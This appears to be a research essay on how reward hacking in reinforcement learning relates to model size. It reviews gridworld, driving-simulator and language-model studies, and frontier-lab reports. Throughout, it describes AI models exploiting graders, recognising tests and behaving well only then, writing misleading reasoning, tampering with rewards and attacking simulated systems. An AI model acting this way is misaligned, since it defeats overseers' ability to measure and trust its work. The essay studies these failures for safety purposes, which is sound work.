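Five of the nine proxies caused harm, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all proxies that do so runs from about 27 to 81 percent. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 95 proxies.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty. Four of the nine proxies share a traffic simulator, so their results may be correlated and carry less information than four independent cases. The sample also wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies for environments they selected for requiring a balance of several aims. Researchers who study hacking have good reason to pick proxies that might produce it, but the share of proxies that do depends partly on those choices, and no interval formula corrects for that.

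A better sample would be rewards that people wrote while trying to get them right. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for a gridworld. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Sixteen of the 30 people submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. Under one of these rewards, the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. The study did not vary network size, so it does not show how many of these mistakes a larger agent would exploit more.

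### Rewards that suit one set of training choices

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward function that works well in one training set-up works well in another. Each reward function in their gridworld consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores on the true measure. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. They repeated this with 107 functions and four learning algorithms.

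The table gives the correlation between the rankings, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the learning rate sets the size of each update.

| What changed | Reward functions | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
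| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that about 54 percent of pairs kept their order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Over 1,000 repeated trials, one reward function averaged a total score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Random differences between runs also push the correlations towards zero, so the table may overstate the effect of the settings. The scores add up performance over all of training, so they count slow learning as failure. All of these results come from one gridworld.

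If settings such as the discount factor determine which rewards work, they may also determine which proxies a larger agent exploits. Suppose braking on the ramp loses 1 point of proxy reward now and gains 2 points ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later gain is worth 1.81 points, so an agent able to foresee it should brake. With a discount factor of 0.8, the gain is worth only 0.21 points, so braking lowers the discounted return for an agent of any size. A sweep over network sizes could therefore find a phase transition at 0.99 and no change at 0.8.

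In real experiments too, the apparent effect of model size can depend on other parts of the setup. Riverraid, where larger agents did no worse, was also the only environment in the 2022 sweep that used IMPALA, so the algorithm may partly explain the result. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, larger models hacked less under DAPO but not under RLOO. Prime Intellect found that, with no system prompt, hacking rose sharply after 64 steps in a model with 1 billion parameters and after 66 in one with 3 billion. When a system prompt allowed the models to optimise for any scoring pattern, hacking rose sharply after 51 steps in the smaller model but not within 100 in the larger one. Adding one line of text changed the apparent effect of size from almost nothing to a large delay, but Prime Intellect reports only one figure for each condition, so chance may explain the difference.

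A capacity trend measured under one setting is a finding about that setting. It is more general if the trend also holds with a different algorithm and discount factor, with the learning rate tuned separately for each model size.

### Why one run per size misleads

Random variation between runs is a further problem, as the runs by Laidlaw and colleagues at the merge showed. To measure this variation in language models, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva trained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of the eight recipes, then repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The median onset of hacking differed between the two groups by 24 percent on average, and by 45 percent for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last. Even with five runs per size, an experimenter could therefore miss a modest effect of capacity or see one that doesn't exist.

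Chance is much more likely to look like an effect of size when each agent is run only once. Suppose that agents of two sizes both end up hacking in half of all runs. With one run per size, there is a 25 percent chance that only the larger agent hacks and a 25 percent chance that only the smaller one does. With five runs per size, there is only about a 5 percent chance that the larger agent hacks in at least three more runs than the smaller one.

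Some recent studies allow for this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses four or five runs per condition to test whether reward hacking still leads to other misbehaviour after a model has read documents presenting it as acceptable. The older evidence is thinner. Pan and colleagues assembled a collection of policies to test their detectors. It contains 23 policies of various sizes for average speed at the merge, 7 of which they labelled problematic, and between 10 and 16 for each of the other proxies. These numbers are enough to show a broad trend but not to locate a threshold precisely.

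### Many exploits and moving targets

Small environments usually contain one or two loopholes, while a large software task may contain many. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of programming projects that take agents several hours, lists loopholes such as answer files left behind by mistake, programs that run automatically during a build, and tools the agent can overwrite.

More exploits could either widen or erase the difference in reward hacking between small and large agents. Suppose a small agent has a 1 percent chance of finding any given exploit during training and a large agent has a 3 percent chance. If there is only one exploit, both agents almost always miss it. With 100 independent exploits, the small agent finds at least one 63 percent of the time and the large agent 95 percent of the time. With 1,000, both are almost certain to find one.

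Experiments with a fixed proxy also leave out the repairs developers make to rewards during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, hacks and faulty set-ups were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them, and in April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month.

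Developers probably patch the easiest exploits first. Those that remain may take more capacity to find, so patching could reduce hacking overall while making it rise more steeply with model size. The trend could also reverse if developers train their largest models more carefully.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on simulated regulations. Whenever the model exploited a loophole during training, they added a rule that closed it, and the model moved on to subtler loopholes. On regulations with a real history, it rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that institutions later closed. The reward partly forced the model to keep searching, because a strategy that broke a new rule earned nothing and one that beat the best score so far earned extra.

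### Knowing that something computes a reward

The agents in the gridworlds and driving simulators had no information about how their reward was calculated. A language model has read about graders and tests, and can reason about how to pass them. It could therefore look for an exploit deliberately instead of finding one by chance, which would make hacking rise with capability. It could also recognise a test and behave well only while being tested, as the results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest, which would make measured hacking fall.

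*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* isolates this tendency. The model has to output a number, and the prompt contains a hint that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the direct instructions. The experiment tests OpenAI's o3 early and late in reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, as well as the released version. The late version followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so when the prompt called the quantity a "score" or a "grade", but not a "cost" or a "loss". It also worked out a hint written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

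According to the post, these results are hard to interpret because the model considers many readings of the prompt and may decide that the hint reveals what the tester really wants. The released o3 followed the hint less often, probably because of safety training in between. All the versions are stages of one model, so training caused the change, not added parameters. The experiment does show that training on rewards can change how much a model attends to reward itself, which no sweep over small driving networks could reveal.

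There are signs of the same thing in ordinary training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The version published by OpenAI says that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. The hacking that led Anthropic to discard three days of training included notes to "the reviewer" in the model's code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

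### Long tasks

A task's length changes how much work cheating takes compared with solving the task honestly. In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task. That saving could make agents of any size more likely to cheat. But several of the attempts took more than 30 steps, and weaker agents may be unable to carry out exploits that long. Agents attempted exploits on 15 of the 20 tasks examined, and none of the attempts earned any reward, so good safeguards can prevent cheating from being rewarded even on long tasks.

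A long session also gives an agent time to discover an exploit and keep using it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had models play a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the five models hacked. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but after hacking once they almost always did so again. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of discovering an exploit in each game and uses it from then on, a test with one game will show a hacking rate of 5 percent, while a session of 20 games will average 39 percent. Short tests could therefore miss most of the hacking, and a small difference between model sizes in the chance of discovery could lead to a large difference in hacking rates over a long session.

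Extra time doesn't reliably stop agents from hacking their reward. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between coding agents' pass rates on visible and held-out tests persisted, and sometimes grew, as the agents kept revising their programs, though the gap partly reflects skill.

### What small experiments do better

Small experiments are still needed despite these omissions. In a small environment, researchers can compute the true reward, change capacity while holding everything else fixed, and afford to repeat their runs. One of Prime Intellect's runs took half an hour and cost 64 cents. The exploit was a single planted word, so a program could detect it with certainty.

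That control let Prime Intellect change only the difficulty of the visible task, with "silver" as the rewarded word. When the model had to pass every check on its writing to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 38 steps. Reaching that level took 77 steps when the model could improve steadily on seven checks, and 47 when it faced only the easiest check, which it passed from the start. The model turned to the hidden reward fastest when it had little to gain from the real task, which supports the idea that capacity can reduce hacking by making honest progress possible. However, this environment could not show whether a larger network gains access to exploits that a smaller one lacks, because writing "silver" takes almost no capacity.

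Behaviour learned in a small environment can also spread beyond it. Models that Khalifa and colleagues had trained on their arithmetic puzzle went on to cheat at ordinary coding problems. Small experiments can also guide larger ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva used their simulator to choose four orders in which to present the coding problems. In real training, these delayed the onset of hacking by 97 percent on average compared with four standard orders. Two of the standard orders might be expected to do badly, since one put the most hackable problems first and the other put the easiest first.

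### The weakness of evidence from the largest models

Unlike small experiments, studies of frontier systems test the models people are worried about, but outsiders can rarely tell what caused a result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models and tools to reproduce a developer's finding that reward hacking in training leads to wider misbehaviour. The models hacked consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests. Adding a KL penalty also led models to hack while writing reasoning that claimed to solve the problem. When a developer's full training recipe isn't public, outsiders can't tell which difference in training explains a mismatch like this.

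Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The model was willing to tamper with its reward and to attack simulated computer systems to complete a task. This is unusually direct evidence that real training environments can produce the effect. But Anthropic selected the environments for their flaws, as researchers do with toy proxies, and a single model can't show how the effect changes with model size. Anthropic reported flagging more than 10 percent of its environments during the freeze. This is the nearest thing to a base rate, but it combines hackable rewards with broken tasks and faulty set-ups.

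The true reward is also less certain, because on open-ended tasks another model often has to judge it. Liu, Mou and colleagues checked their judge with unusual care and found that it agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 cases, while the two people who first labelled the cases agreed with each other on 83. But a judge with good overall agreement can distort a comparison between model sizes. Suppose a small and a large model both cheat on 20 percent of tasks, and the judge catches 90 percent of the small model's crude exploits but only 45 percent of the large model's subtler ones. The measured rates will be 18 and 9 percent, so the large model will seem to cheat half as often.

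Developers with full access to their models can miss problems too. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some environments that its automated monitors had correctly flagged. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.
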